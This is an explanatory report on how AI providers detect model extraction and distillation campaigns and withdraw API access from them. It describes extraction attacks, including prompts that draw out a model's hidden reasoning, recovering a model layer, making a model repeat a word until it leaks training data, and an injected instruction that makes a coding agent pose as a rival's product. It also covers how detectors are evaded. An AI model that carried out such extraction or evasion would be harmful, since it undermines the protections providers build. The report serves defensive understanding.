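# Revoking API access to AI models when data extraction is suspected

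## How access to a hosted model is granted and withdrawn

Revoking API access to an AI model means withdrawing a customer's permission to use it over the internet. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, run their strongest models on their own servers or those of a cloud company such as Amazon, and sell customers the answers rather than copies of the models. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. The customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Because the model has to run on those servers for each request, the company can stop answering at any time.

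A company may revoke a customer's access because it suspects an extraction attempt, which means querying the model systematically to copy its abilities or to recover something the company keeps secret. A campaign is an extraction attempt that someone directs through many accounts at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to campaigns by three Chinese laboratories. Revocations range from disabling one customer's key to withdrawing a model worldwide, as happened with two Claude models in June 2026.

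A developer cannot revoke access to a model that people have already downloaded. A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run, copy or retrain the model without sending a request to anyone. The developer can end the licence and go to court, but cannot switch the model off. Thinking Machines, which offers both hosted and downloadable models, has a separate category in its *Service Terms of Use*, "Available Weights", for open models that customers may download and store. Revocation also cannot remove answers that an extractor has already saved from a hosted model. It only prevents the extractor from getting more.

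A control prepared in advance to revoke access quickly, without a change to the software, is often called a kill switch. In this report, the switch cuts off users of a model, and the model itself may be working properly. Writers on AI safety usually use the term for a way to halt an AI agent (a model that acts by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer) once it starts doing something its operators do not want. In office software, it can mean a setting with which a firm turns off an AI feature for its own staff. Cutting off a user can also affect an agent, since an agent that depends on a hosted model can get no more answers from it once its key stops working.

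### The path of one request

A small firm that wants its complaint-sorting program to use a hosted model first opens an account with the provider and sets up an organisation, the unit to which the provider attaches bills and limits. The firm then creates an API key, a long secret string that the program sends with every request. Anyone who has the string can use it, so OpenAI tells customers to keep keys out of web pages and apps. OpenAI's *API Overview* also describes short-lived access tokens, which a program can use instead of a standing key.

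An OpenAI organisation contains projects, which hold the API keys. An administrator can delete a single key or archive a whole project. Anthropic has workspaces instead of projects, and a Claude key can be active, inactive, archived or expired, according to Anthropic's *API Keys*.

Some API keys keep working after the person who created them leaves the organisation. According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, a personal key stops working when its user leaves, but an ordinary workspace key does not. A key that belongs to a service account (an identity for a program rather than a person) also keeps working until someone archives the service account. These rules are for a customer's own administrators, but a provider that wants to cut off an extractor faces the same problem, and would have to make sure that closing an account also disables the keys its owner left behind.

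A request must pass several checks before it reaches the model. For Anthropic's own API, the network company Cloudflare rejects oversized requests before they reach Anthropic's servers. The servers then accept a request only if it has a valid key and permission for what it asks for, and if the organisation sending it has not used up its limits. Each kind of failure has a numbered error code. OpenAI also refuses requests from countries it does not support, and customers can have it refuse requests from any internet address not on a list they provide.

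The error codes are little help to someone who wants to know why they lost access. In Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, code 401 covers a revoked key, an expired key and a mistyped one. OpenAI's 401 for invalid authentication can mean that the key has been revoked, belongs to the wrong organisation, or lacks permission for that part of the service. A firm whose key was revoked on suspicion of extraction could therefore assume at first that it had mistyped the key.

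A request that passes goes to an endpoint, the network address for a particular model. One model may have several endpoints. OpenAI has separate ones for each of ten regions where customers may want their data, and Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon. On Claude Platform on AWS, a 401 error can mean a fault in the customer's Amazon credentials, and every response includes two identifying numbers, one for finding the request in Amazon's records and one for Anthropic's support staff. Anthropic's tools for managing members and keys are not available there. Cutting off a customer who came through Amazon therefore probably takes different steps from cutting off a direct customer.

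When the API returns the model's answer with a request number, the provider keeps a record. These records, called telemetry, cover the time, volume, origin, account and content of requests, and any suspicion of extraction has to start from them. By default, OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs can include prompts, responses and the outputs of automatic classifiers run on them, and OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services. OpenAI says that separate audit logs record administrative changes, such as edits to users, projects and keys.

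With OpenAI's approval, some customers can have the content of their requests left out of the abuse logs, as a hospital or a bank might want. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this arrangement for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate a severe risk, but it promises to tell the customer in writing beforehand. That notice would presumably alert a customer who was extracting data.

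### What the provider can switch off

The provider can cut off access at almost every step on this path. It can disable the key, the account that owns it, the organisation or the endpoint, and it can refuse a whole country. Its contract gives it the right to do so, on conditions that differ between companies. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to suspend "any portion or all of the Services" when it "reasonably believes or determines" that a customer is breaking the rules on use, so it can act without having proved a violation.

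OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement allows suspension when a customer violates the agreement, when the law requires it, or when suspension is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". That term includes any use that could reasonably result in a security risk or in liability for OpenAI. Suspicion alone seems to fit best under this last ground. If the offender is one user inside a customer's account, OpenAI may ask the customer to act first, and steps in itself if the customer is slow.

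The table sets out the scopes of revocation from the narrowest to the widest.

| Scope | What stops working | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Key | One credential | Whoever uses that key. Other keys in the organisation still work. |
| Account | One user's login and the keys tied to it | That user, and any program running on the user's personal keys |
| Organisation | Every key, project and member under one customer | The customer's whole staff, and the public if the customer's own product relies on the model |
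| Network of accounts | All accounts that the provider links to one operator | The operator, and anyone whose requests passed through the same accounts |
| Region | Requests from a country, or an endpoint that serves a region | Everyone there, whatever they were doing |
| Whole model | One model, for all customers in all regions (a global revocation) | Every user of that model. The provider's other models can stay up. |

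Innocent people start to lose access in large numbers when a provider revokes access beyond a single organisation. Anthropic described one reselling service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms, and mixed extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Banning one account had little effect because another replaced it. Closing the whole network would also cut off the unrelated customers, some of whom may not have known they were buying from an unauthorised reseller.

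Anthropic offers no commercial access in China, nor to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. An internet address can show roughly where a request came from, but not who owns the company that sent it. To enforce the restriction on subsidiaries, Anthropic needs information about the customer's identity, which its terms oblige customers to supply on reasonable request.

### What an extractor may want

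The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed mainly targeted the model's abilities, especially in coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. They used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The extractor sends a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar answers to similar prompts. An extractor can also use the stronger model to grade answers. One laboratory had Claude do this against a marking scheme, so that the grades could guide the training of its own model.

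The idea of copying a model through its API is a decade old. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models on the commercial services of BigML and Amazon, using the confidence scores returned with each prediction. A simple logistic model, for example, turns n input numbers x into a probability p, and its confidence score obeys ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b, where the n weights w and the constant b are secret. Each query gives one linear equation, so n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for w and b. Without the scores, an attacker had to train a new model on the answers alone. The paper describes this method as less effective but still potentially harmful, and people who distill language models now do more or less the same thing.

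Hidden reasoning is a newer target of data extraction. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often withhold some or all of that text. The steps make good training material because they show how to reach an answer. Anthropic reported in 2026 that DeepSeek's prompts had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down step by step, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Prompts like DeepSeek's produce a plausible account of how to reach the answer, which may differ from the steps the model actually wrote but may still be good enough to train a rival model.

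An extractor may also want the parameters themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one complete layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. A language model's last step is to multiply an internal list of h numbers by a large matrix, which gives a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries, the lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions. An attacker who collects more than h of these lists can find h by counting the directions. It was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The directions also give the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, the team found h and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost under $2,000. This is still far from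 stealing a whole model, because all the other layers stay hidden.

Finally, users can extract training data, parts of which a model can memorise word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to release some of its training data by asking it to repeat the word "poem" forever. The model repeated the word several hundred times, then produced other text, most of it nonsense but a small fraction copied exactly from its training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the attack made the model leak training data at 150 times the rate of normal use. This kind of extraction may harm the people whose writing or personal details were in the data as much as it harms the provider.

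These targets require very different amounts of traffic. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges in the largest of the three campaigns it reported, while $20 of queries was enough to extract a layer of ada. A provider that watched only for heavy use would have a fair chance of noticing a campaign that large but would be very unlikely to notice the layer extraction.

### Why distillation is sometimes allowed

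Distillation is the most awkward of the four aims to police, because providers also practise it and sell it. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and customers may also distil a provider's models, within limits. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) introduced a service that let developers store the answers of a large model such as GPT-4o and use them to train the cheaper GPT-4o mini, all on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* lists distillation as a normal step in a project. The customer gets a cheaper model for its task, and OpenAI keeps the customer because it also hosts the smaller model.

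The providers forbid customers from using outputs to build a competitor. OpenAI's agreement makes an exception for models that classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute or sell them. Anthropic's permitted uses include tools for sentiment analysis, summarising and search. Customers may not use outputs to build general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. Both contracts give the customer ownership of the outputs despite these restrictions.

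Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives commercial and safety reasons. The commercial reason is that a rival that trains on Claude's answers is using Anthropic's investment against it. The safety reason is that a model trained on those answers does not inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses it. In its 2026 post, the company added national security reasons, arguing that foreign laboratories could use such models for military purposes and surveillance, and that distillation undermines American export controls on AI.

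The commercial reason explains the rule better than the safety reason. The rule bars a competitor with strong safeguards from training on Claude's outputs, but lets a customer with no safeguards train a summariser on them. The safety concern is stronger for general-purpose models, which can do much more harm than a sentiment classifier, and most competing models are general-purpose. But a company enforcing this rule is also protecting its revenue, which outsiders have reason to consider when it accuses a rival.

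The line between permitted and prohibited training is also unclear in places. A summariser generates text, and it is hard to say when a good one becomes a model for open-ended text generation. Anthropic's article permits training summarisers on Claude's outputs but a few lines later prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is the normal way to train a summariser. A bigger problem for enforcement is that a customer building a permitted tool and a competitor building a chatbot may send very similar prompts. They differ in the training they do afterwards, usually on their own machines, so the provider has to infer their purpose from their requests.

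## Signs of extraction in one account's traffic

A provider that suspects an account of extraction can start by checking how many requests the account sends, when they arrive and what they contain. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic described extraction traffic as very large numbers of requests in a few areas, with repetitive prompts about things especially useful for training a model. Honest customers can produce much the same pattern. For example, the firm with the complaint-sorting program may send thousands of requests a day, all about complaints and with the same instructions.

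### Volume and timing

Volume is the easiest signal to measure. A provider can count an account's requests, or the tokens in them, per minute, per day or since the account opened. Distillation raises these counts because the new model needs many examples to learn from. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three that Anthropic reported, involved over 150,000 exchanges, and Moonshot's involved over 3.4 million.

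The volume in each account can still be modest. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the 16 million exchanges, or about 670 exchanges per account. The complaint sorter could exceed that in a morning. The accounts probably differed a lot, since Moonshot used only hundreds and must have sent thousands of requests through the average one. But a volume threshold high enough to spare busy customers would miss many accounts like these, and one low enough to catch them would flag a lot of ordinary businesses.

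Timing is also an ambiguous sign. Requests sent at a steady rate all night come from a program rather than a person typing, but the program could be summarising a firm's documents instead of extracting data. Extractors also have a reason to switch quickly to a new model, because better answers make better training data. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. But many ordinary developers try a new model on the day it comes out, so a fast switch is weak evidence unless the account looks suspicious in other ways.

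Counts become more useful when the provider compares them with what it knows about the customer. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI recommended that providers monitor three such comparisons in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*: the ratio of usage to subscription, maximum usage from new accounts, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise.

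Using most of a subscription's allowance can be a sign that an account is shared. A subscription has a flat price, so each answer costs less the more the account is used. The agencies reported that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. An account shared this way would run close to its allowance week after week, while most subscribers presumably use much less. However, an enthusiast who leaves a coding agent running all day on a personal plan would also come close to the allowance.

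A new account that immediately sends as much traffic as its limits allow is suspicious because most customers need time to write and test their software. An extractor who has just lost one account already has working software and wants to collect as much as possible before losing the next. But a firm that moves a finished product from another provider also has working software, and may send its full traffic on the first day.

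Enterprise-scale throughput is little evidence of extraction when the customer is a large enterprise, but it is more surprising from an account registered to an individual or a student. Even then, there may be an innocent explanation, such as a small company's app suddenly becoming popular or a university group testing a model on a long list of questions. The provider can often find out by asking the customer, though an extractor can also give a plausible explanation.

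A provider can make all three of the agencies' comparisons without reading any prompts, so it could use them even for a hospital or a bank whose content it has agreed to leave out of its abuse logs. But it will usually need to know what the requests contain to tell a busy customer from an extractor.

### What the prompts ask for

Extractors tend to send similar prompts many times. Anthropic published an approximate version of one prompt it had seen, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". Many people might send a prompt like that, but Anthropic found the pattern when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same ability.

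A provider can measure repetition in one account by removing the parts of the prompts that change and counting how many requests share the remaining text, called a template. Extractors and almost all other programs that use a model need templates because writing a hundred thousand prompts by hand is impractical, so a high count mostly shows that software wrote the prompts.

The parts that change may be more informative. The complaint sorter fills its template with whatever the public sends, including duplicates, spelling mistakes and a rush of similar complaints after a bad week for deliveries. An extractor benefits from covering an ability evenly and avoiding duplicates, since a second copy of an example adds little to training. A provider could look for this unnatural evenness, but customers testing a product with made-up examples before launch would show it too.

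One simple way to measure how much an account concentrates on one ability is to sort its requests into topics, work out each topic's share of the requests, and add up the squares of the shares. An account with all its requests in one topic scores 1, and an account that spreads them evenly over ten topics scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. An account used by a laboratory to fix a particular weakness in its own model would score high. MiniMax, for example, targeted coding and tool use.

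However, the complaint sorter would score 1, as would most products that do a single job. Some extractors would score low because they target many abilities. The agencies' list of what DeepSeek distilled includes legal work, creative writing, question answering and coaching, and Anthropic described DeepSeek's target as reasoning "across diverse tasks". An account in such a campaign would score high only if the extractor gave each account its own subject. The ability that the requests concentrate on is also useful evidence, because a rival laboratory has little use for complaint sorting and a great deal for coding, although many honest customers also want coding.

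Requests for step-by-step reasoning are a more specific signal. Anthropic has built systems to detect prompts that draw out reasoning for use as training data. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillers.

Many people have good reasons to ask a model to show its steps. A student wants to see how to solve an equation, and an accountant wants to check how the model reached a total. A request for the model's hidden reasoning has fewer innocent explanations. Curious users and safety researchers sometimes try to get it, but few ordinary products depend on it. A provider would be wise to be much more suspicious of an account that asks for hidden reasoning thousands of times than of one that asks for steps just as often.

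Grading requests can also be a sign that someone is training a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A strong hosted model can supply the scores. The provider would see prompts that contain a task, an answer, a marking scheme and a request for a mark. Many different answers to the same task would be stronger evidence, because reinforcement learning often compares several attempts. Anthropic also reported that some extractors use Claude to produce tens of thousands of such tasks.

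Grading answers also has ordinary uses. A firm may have a stronger model grade a sample of its customer-service chatbot's replies every night, and a school may use a model to help mark essays. If the firm is comparing several versions of its chatbot, its traffic could be nearly identical to an extractor's.

Another sign is an instruction for the model to present itself as another company's product. According to the agencies, MiniMax used injected instructions to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, behave as though it were a MiniMax product, possibly because a model trained on Claude's answers may otherwise introduce itself as Claude. Businesses routinely give a hosted model their own brand name, so the instruction would be suspicious mainly when the brand belongs to a rival AI laboratory.

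Heavy use, a fixed template and concentration on one topic often occur together because the customer has written a program to do one job, so a provider cannot simply count how many signals an account shows. All three signals from the complaint sorter would give the provider hardly more evidence of extraction than one. A request for hidden reasoning adds more evidence, because an ordinary program has no particular need to make it.

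### PRADA, an early detector for image classifiers

Researchers tried to detect such patterns automatically well before the current language models existed. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed what they believed was the first general method for detecting the extraction of a neural network. They worked with image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as a digit or a type of road sign. Their method measures how each picture a client sends relates to the ones before it, rather than judging any picture on its own.

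The idea depends on how extractors chose their pictures at the time. An extractor usually had only a few real pictures and made more by changing each one by a fixed amount, in a direction likely to reveal something about the model. Many pictures were therefore about the same distance from an earlier one. Honest clients do not control these distances, so Juuti and colleagues expected the distances in honest traffic to follow something close to a normal distribution, or bell curve.

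PRADA tests this in four steps:

1. The classifier assigns the new picture x to a category c.
2. PRADA measures the distance from x to each earlier picture it has kept for c, and records the smallest. For pictures, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels.
3. It keeps x for future comparisons only if this smallest distance is above a limit, the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances for the pictures already kept. This saves memory by leaving out near-duplicates.
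4. Once it has more than 100 distances for a client, it discards any that are over three standard deviations from the mean, and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution.

The test in the last step is the Shapiro–Wilk test. It puts the n distances in order, from d₍₁₎ to d₍ₙ₎, and calculates

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

where d̄ is the mean distance and the constants aᵢ come from the values one would expect in an ordered sample from a normal distribution. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances do not fit a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ. The provider chooses δ, and a higher value catches more extractors but also more honest clients.

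Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. They simulated 30 honest clients, each sending 6,000 pictures, divided these queries into groups of 50, and counted any group with an alarm as a false positive. They also ran four attacks, and the table shows how many queries each had made when PRADA detected it. The line-search attack comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who had copied models from BigML and Amazon, and the Papernot attack comes from another earlier team. Juuti and colleagues devised the other two.

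| Classifier | Threshold δ | False positives (groups of 50 queries) | Line-search attack | Papernot attack | Random-direction attack | Colour attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not run |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out road sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

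PRADA usually raised the alarm soon after an attack switched to artificial pictures. The Papernot attack on the digit classifier began with 100 real pictures, so PRADA detected it after about 20 artificial ones. The line-search attack went undetected for longer because it began with about 5,000 random pictures, but it was also slow to copy the model.

The "road sequences" in the last row were meant to imitate a self-driving car, which photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Each sequence had 30 pictures of one sign. Pictures were close to others in the same sequence but far from those in other sequences, so the distances did not fit a bell curve. At a threshold of 0.94, high enough to catch the random-direction attack, PRADA produced many false positives on these sequences. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA perhaps could not be used reliably in every setting.

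In another test, an extractor who knew the detector's method and threshold evaded it by adding useless queries, but needed roughly three to ten of them for each useful one. Even a detector that people can evade may therefore make extraction more expensive.

Later attacks avoided this problem. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes another defence, includes a test of PRADA against an attack called KnockoffNets. In this attack, the extractor sends real pictures from an unrelated collection, such as photographs of clothes to a digit classifier. PRADA could not reliably separate this traffic from honest use, because the extractor had not artificially controlled the distances between the pictures.

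PRADA fits language models poorly for similar reasons. A distiller can send natural questions, as KnockoffNets sends natural pictures. Prompts also have no obvious equivalent of the distance between pixels, since two prompts that differ by one word can have opposite meanings and two that share no words can mean the same thing. A provider could use another model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure distances between the lists. But honest users' prompts would often fail the normality test. The complaint sorter's requests share a template, so they would bunch together like photographs of one road sign. Language models also lack the small fixed set of categories that PRADA uses to decide which queries to compare.

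The general approach of looking at how requests relate to each other has lasted better than the test. In Anthropic's example of the data analyst prompt, each request looked harmless by itself, so detecting extraction also depends on the relation between requests.

### Classifiers for language models

Language model providers now use classifiers that can assess the meaning of a request. Checking every conversation with a strong model would be expensive, so much of the recent work tries to reduce the cost. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then outputs whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence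 explanation.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the servers still hold the results of processing the conversation and have to process only the new instruction and a few words of output. In a test on Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues reported that, since Anthropic began using the method in June 2026, it had uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

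The figures cover misuse in general, including cyberattacks, so it is unclear how well the method would detect distillation. A single conversation from a cyberattack often contains something alarming, but a distiller's request for help with a coding exercise does not, and Claude would have little reason to flag it without information about the account's other requests. The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, which may itself have missed some harmful conversations.

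Another way to save money is to use two classifiers in sequence. A cheap one checks every exchange, and a more accurate and expensive one checks only those that the first one flags. Anthropic developed a system of this kind against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a classifier that checked both the user's prompt and the model's answer cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power. Putting a lighter classifier in front of it reduced the computing power needed. The first classifier could also make more mistakes without annoying customers, because its flags led to a second check instead of a refusal.

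Suppose a provider runs one classifier on a million exchanges, 1,000 of which are extraction attempts, and runs a second classifier only on the exchanges the first one flags. The first classifier flags 95% of the attempts and 2% of the innocent exchanges, which is 950 + 19,980 = 20,930 exchanges. If it uses one unit of compute per exchange and the second classifier uses 50, the total is about 2 million units. Running the second classifier on everything would use 50 million. If the second classifier clears 95% of the innocent exchanges it checks, 999 remain flagged, which is 0.1% of all innocent exchanges.

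The weakness is that the second classifier only checks attempts that the first one flags. In this example the first misses 50 attempts, so the second can't catch them, however accurate it is.

In 2026, Anthropic used a two-stage classifier to detect distillation. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published that October, credits a group of new measures with reducing the data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. The classifier looks for direct or indirect attempts to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Anthropic's staff and outside testers tried to get past the filters, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic put the false positive rate below 0.1%, apparently as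 a share of requests rather than accounts.

Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are easier for a classifier to detect than distillation in general, because the request itself contains the evidence, or at least an attempt to disguise it. An extractor who only wants ordinary answers doesn't need to ask for reasoning, so the provider has to rely on patterns across many requests.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also focuses on hidden reasoning. The company combines classifiers with changes to the model's training, protections in the API, and investigations of coordinated campaigns. In one internal test, an adaptive automated attacker tried to recover reasoning the model had produced for an earlier prompt. It succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. Because both the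 model and the safeguards differed, the test does not show how much of the improvement came from detection.

### A limit on defences that only watch queries

An extractor who knows what signs a detector looks for can try to send queries without them. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies whether any detector could guarantee success against such an extractor. Karchmer calls a defence observational if it tries to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and prevents them from copying the model.

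Karchmer proved that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient observational defence that meets a basic standard of completeness can also be sound for the class of models that decision trees of polynomial size can compute. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the input, and its size is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input variables.

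The assumption concerns a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. Someone picks a secret list s of n bits, each 0 or 1. A solver receives many random lists a, each with a bit

b = a·s + e (mod 2)

where a·s counts the positions in which both lists have a 1, and e is an error that is usually 0 but sometimes 1. The solver has to find s. Without the errors, about n of these equations would be enough, as n + 1 queries are enough to solve for the weights of a logistic model. With them, the usual method fails, because combining equations also combines their errors. Karchmer's theorem needs the subexponential version of the assumption. Roughly, this means that the problem stays hard even for an algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial, though more slowly than a full exponential. Nobody has proved the assumption.

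The proof uses covert learning, a technique Karchmer developed earlier with Ran Canetti. The extractor uses a secret to construct queries that look ordinary to anyone without it, then uses the same secret to learn about the model from the answers. The assumption implies that an efficient defence cannot reliably tell these queries from honest ones. The extractor does not need to know how the defence works or adapt to it.

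The theorem rules out a guarantee that a detector will catch every possible extractor, but detectors can still be useful because real extractors may be much less careful than the one in the proof. DeepSeek's requests for written-out reasoning, for example, were fairly conspicuous. The theorem also does not show that anyone could covertly distil a large language model, which is very different from a small decision tree.

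Karchmer also showed that an observational defence can be both complete and sound for some models, assuming those models are hard to learn from ordinary queries. The defence then only has to stop clients from sending unusual queries. Language models seem to be bad candidates, since distillers already learn a lot from fairly ordinary questions.

A provider could give up completeness and accept that it will cut off some honest customers. It could also go beyond an observational defence, which only watches queries, and subtly alter the answers it gives suspected distillers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended. The theorem also does not cover evidence from outside the queries, such as who pays for an account and which other accounts use the same payment card.

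## Linking many accounts to one extraction campaign

A provider can learn more from a payment card shared by several accounts than from their prompts, because the operators of large campaigns divide their requests among thousands of accounts. The accounts in Anthropic's February case averaged about 670 exchanges each, and those in two disclosures from September 2026 were much less active.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, sent Claude almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about 56 requests per account and fewer than six a day. OpenAI also disclosed a campaign, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted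 an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July, an average of at most four per user over the two days.

A daily limit on each account would hardly have slowed Moonshot. If each account may send L requests a day, an operator who wants N requests in T days needs N / (L × T) accounts. With a limit of 100 a day, 300,000 requests in ten days take 300 accounts, and Moonshot had about 18 times that many. Even a limit of ten a day would have required only 3,000 accounts, and the complaint sorter would reach that limit within minutes.

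Anthropic's September report also covers campaigns by Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), which all develop their own models. The table compares the averages, with OpenAI's case in the last row.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Not given | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
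| Moonshot, relayed requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Alibaba at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Under 860 |
| Zhipu, one pipeline | Ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 |
| Requests matching OpenAI's extraction pattern | Two days in July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | At most 4 |

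Individual accounts may have varied a lot around these averages. Each of OpenAI's 4,000 users sent at least one of the requests, but a handful could have sent most of the other 12,000, and a limit might have caught those few. The counts also include only requests that the companies tied to a campaign. An account could have sent others, especially if a reseller was renting it to several people.

### From ties to clusters

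Instead of judging accounts one at a time, a provider can look for accounts that the same people control and count their requests together. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its system in detail, but the evidence they mention fits a procedure that banks also use against fraud:

1. The provider collects details that accounts under common control might share. These include the payment method, the internet address, the times of requests, the prompt template and the request metadata, meaning information that arrives with a prompt, such as the version of the software that sent it.
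2. It searches for accounts that have one of these details in common. Each match is a tie.
3. It gives each tie a weight according to how rarely unrelated accounts would match in that way.
4. It joins accounts whose ties are strong enough, which sorts them into clusters.
5. It adds up each cluster's traffic and examines it as though a single customer had sent it.

The weight in the third step can be the chance that two accounts under one operator match, divided by the chance that two unrelated accounts match. Suppose 60% of pairs under one operator use the same software version, and so do 20% of unrelated pairs. The weight is then only 3. If 30% of pairs under one operator share a payment card, but only one in ten million unrelated pairs does, the weight is 3 million.

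Even a strong tie between two accounts can be a coincidence when a provider has many accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a match that occurs by chance in one of every ten million pairs would produce about 50,000 false ties. Requiring a second match, unrelated to the first and with a one in a thousand chance of occurring, would cut that to about 50. Providers therefore have good reason to look for two different kinds of tie before linking accounts.

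A shared internet address or payment card can be weak evidence that accounts belong to one campaign, because thousands of students or mobile phone users can share one address and an employer may pay for its whole staff with one card. Metadata can be much more specific. In the February case, Anthropic used it to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, which means spreading work over several accounts to get more of it through and reduce the effect of losing any one account. Unrelated businesses in one time zone all get busy at nine in the morning, so a provider looking for synchronised traffic has to allow for daily rhythms. One account repeatedly starting just as another stops is stronger evidence of coordination. When Anthropic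 banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A move like that could link two pools that shared no payment card or address.

OpenAI widened its search by looking for related prompts. It had seen the extraction pattern from about 4,000 users on the two busiest days, and the wider search found a cluster of more than 15,000 users. A search limited to those two days would have missed most of them.

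Prompts would have been much less help in detecting the requests Moonshot relayed from its own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed these requests to Claude without telling the customers, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers were asking about whatever they needed, so their prompts presumably varied as much as those of honest users, including the duplicates and spelling mistakes. A provider would have to find a campaign like this mainly from the accounts.

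Clusters can also grow too large. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, the procedure may put A and C in one cluster although they have nothing in common. A single address belonging to a popular privacy service could join thousands of strangers. Proxy services, which resell access to people whom the provider doesn't serve, often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a cluster may include a victim whose own program is still using the stolen key. The provider needs to revoke the key in any case, but it should not treat the victim as part of the campaign.

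### Adding up weak evidence

Examining a cluster of accounts as one actor lets a provider combine evidence that would be too weak to act on for a single account. Suppose an account's traffic is 1.2 times as likely if the account is extracting data as if it is honest. This multiplies the odds of extraction by 1.2, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1.2 to 1,000, which is still too low to justify revoking access.

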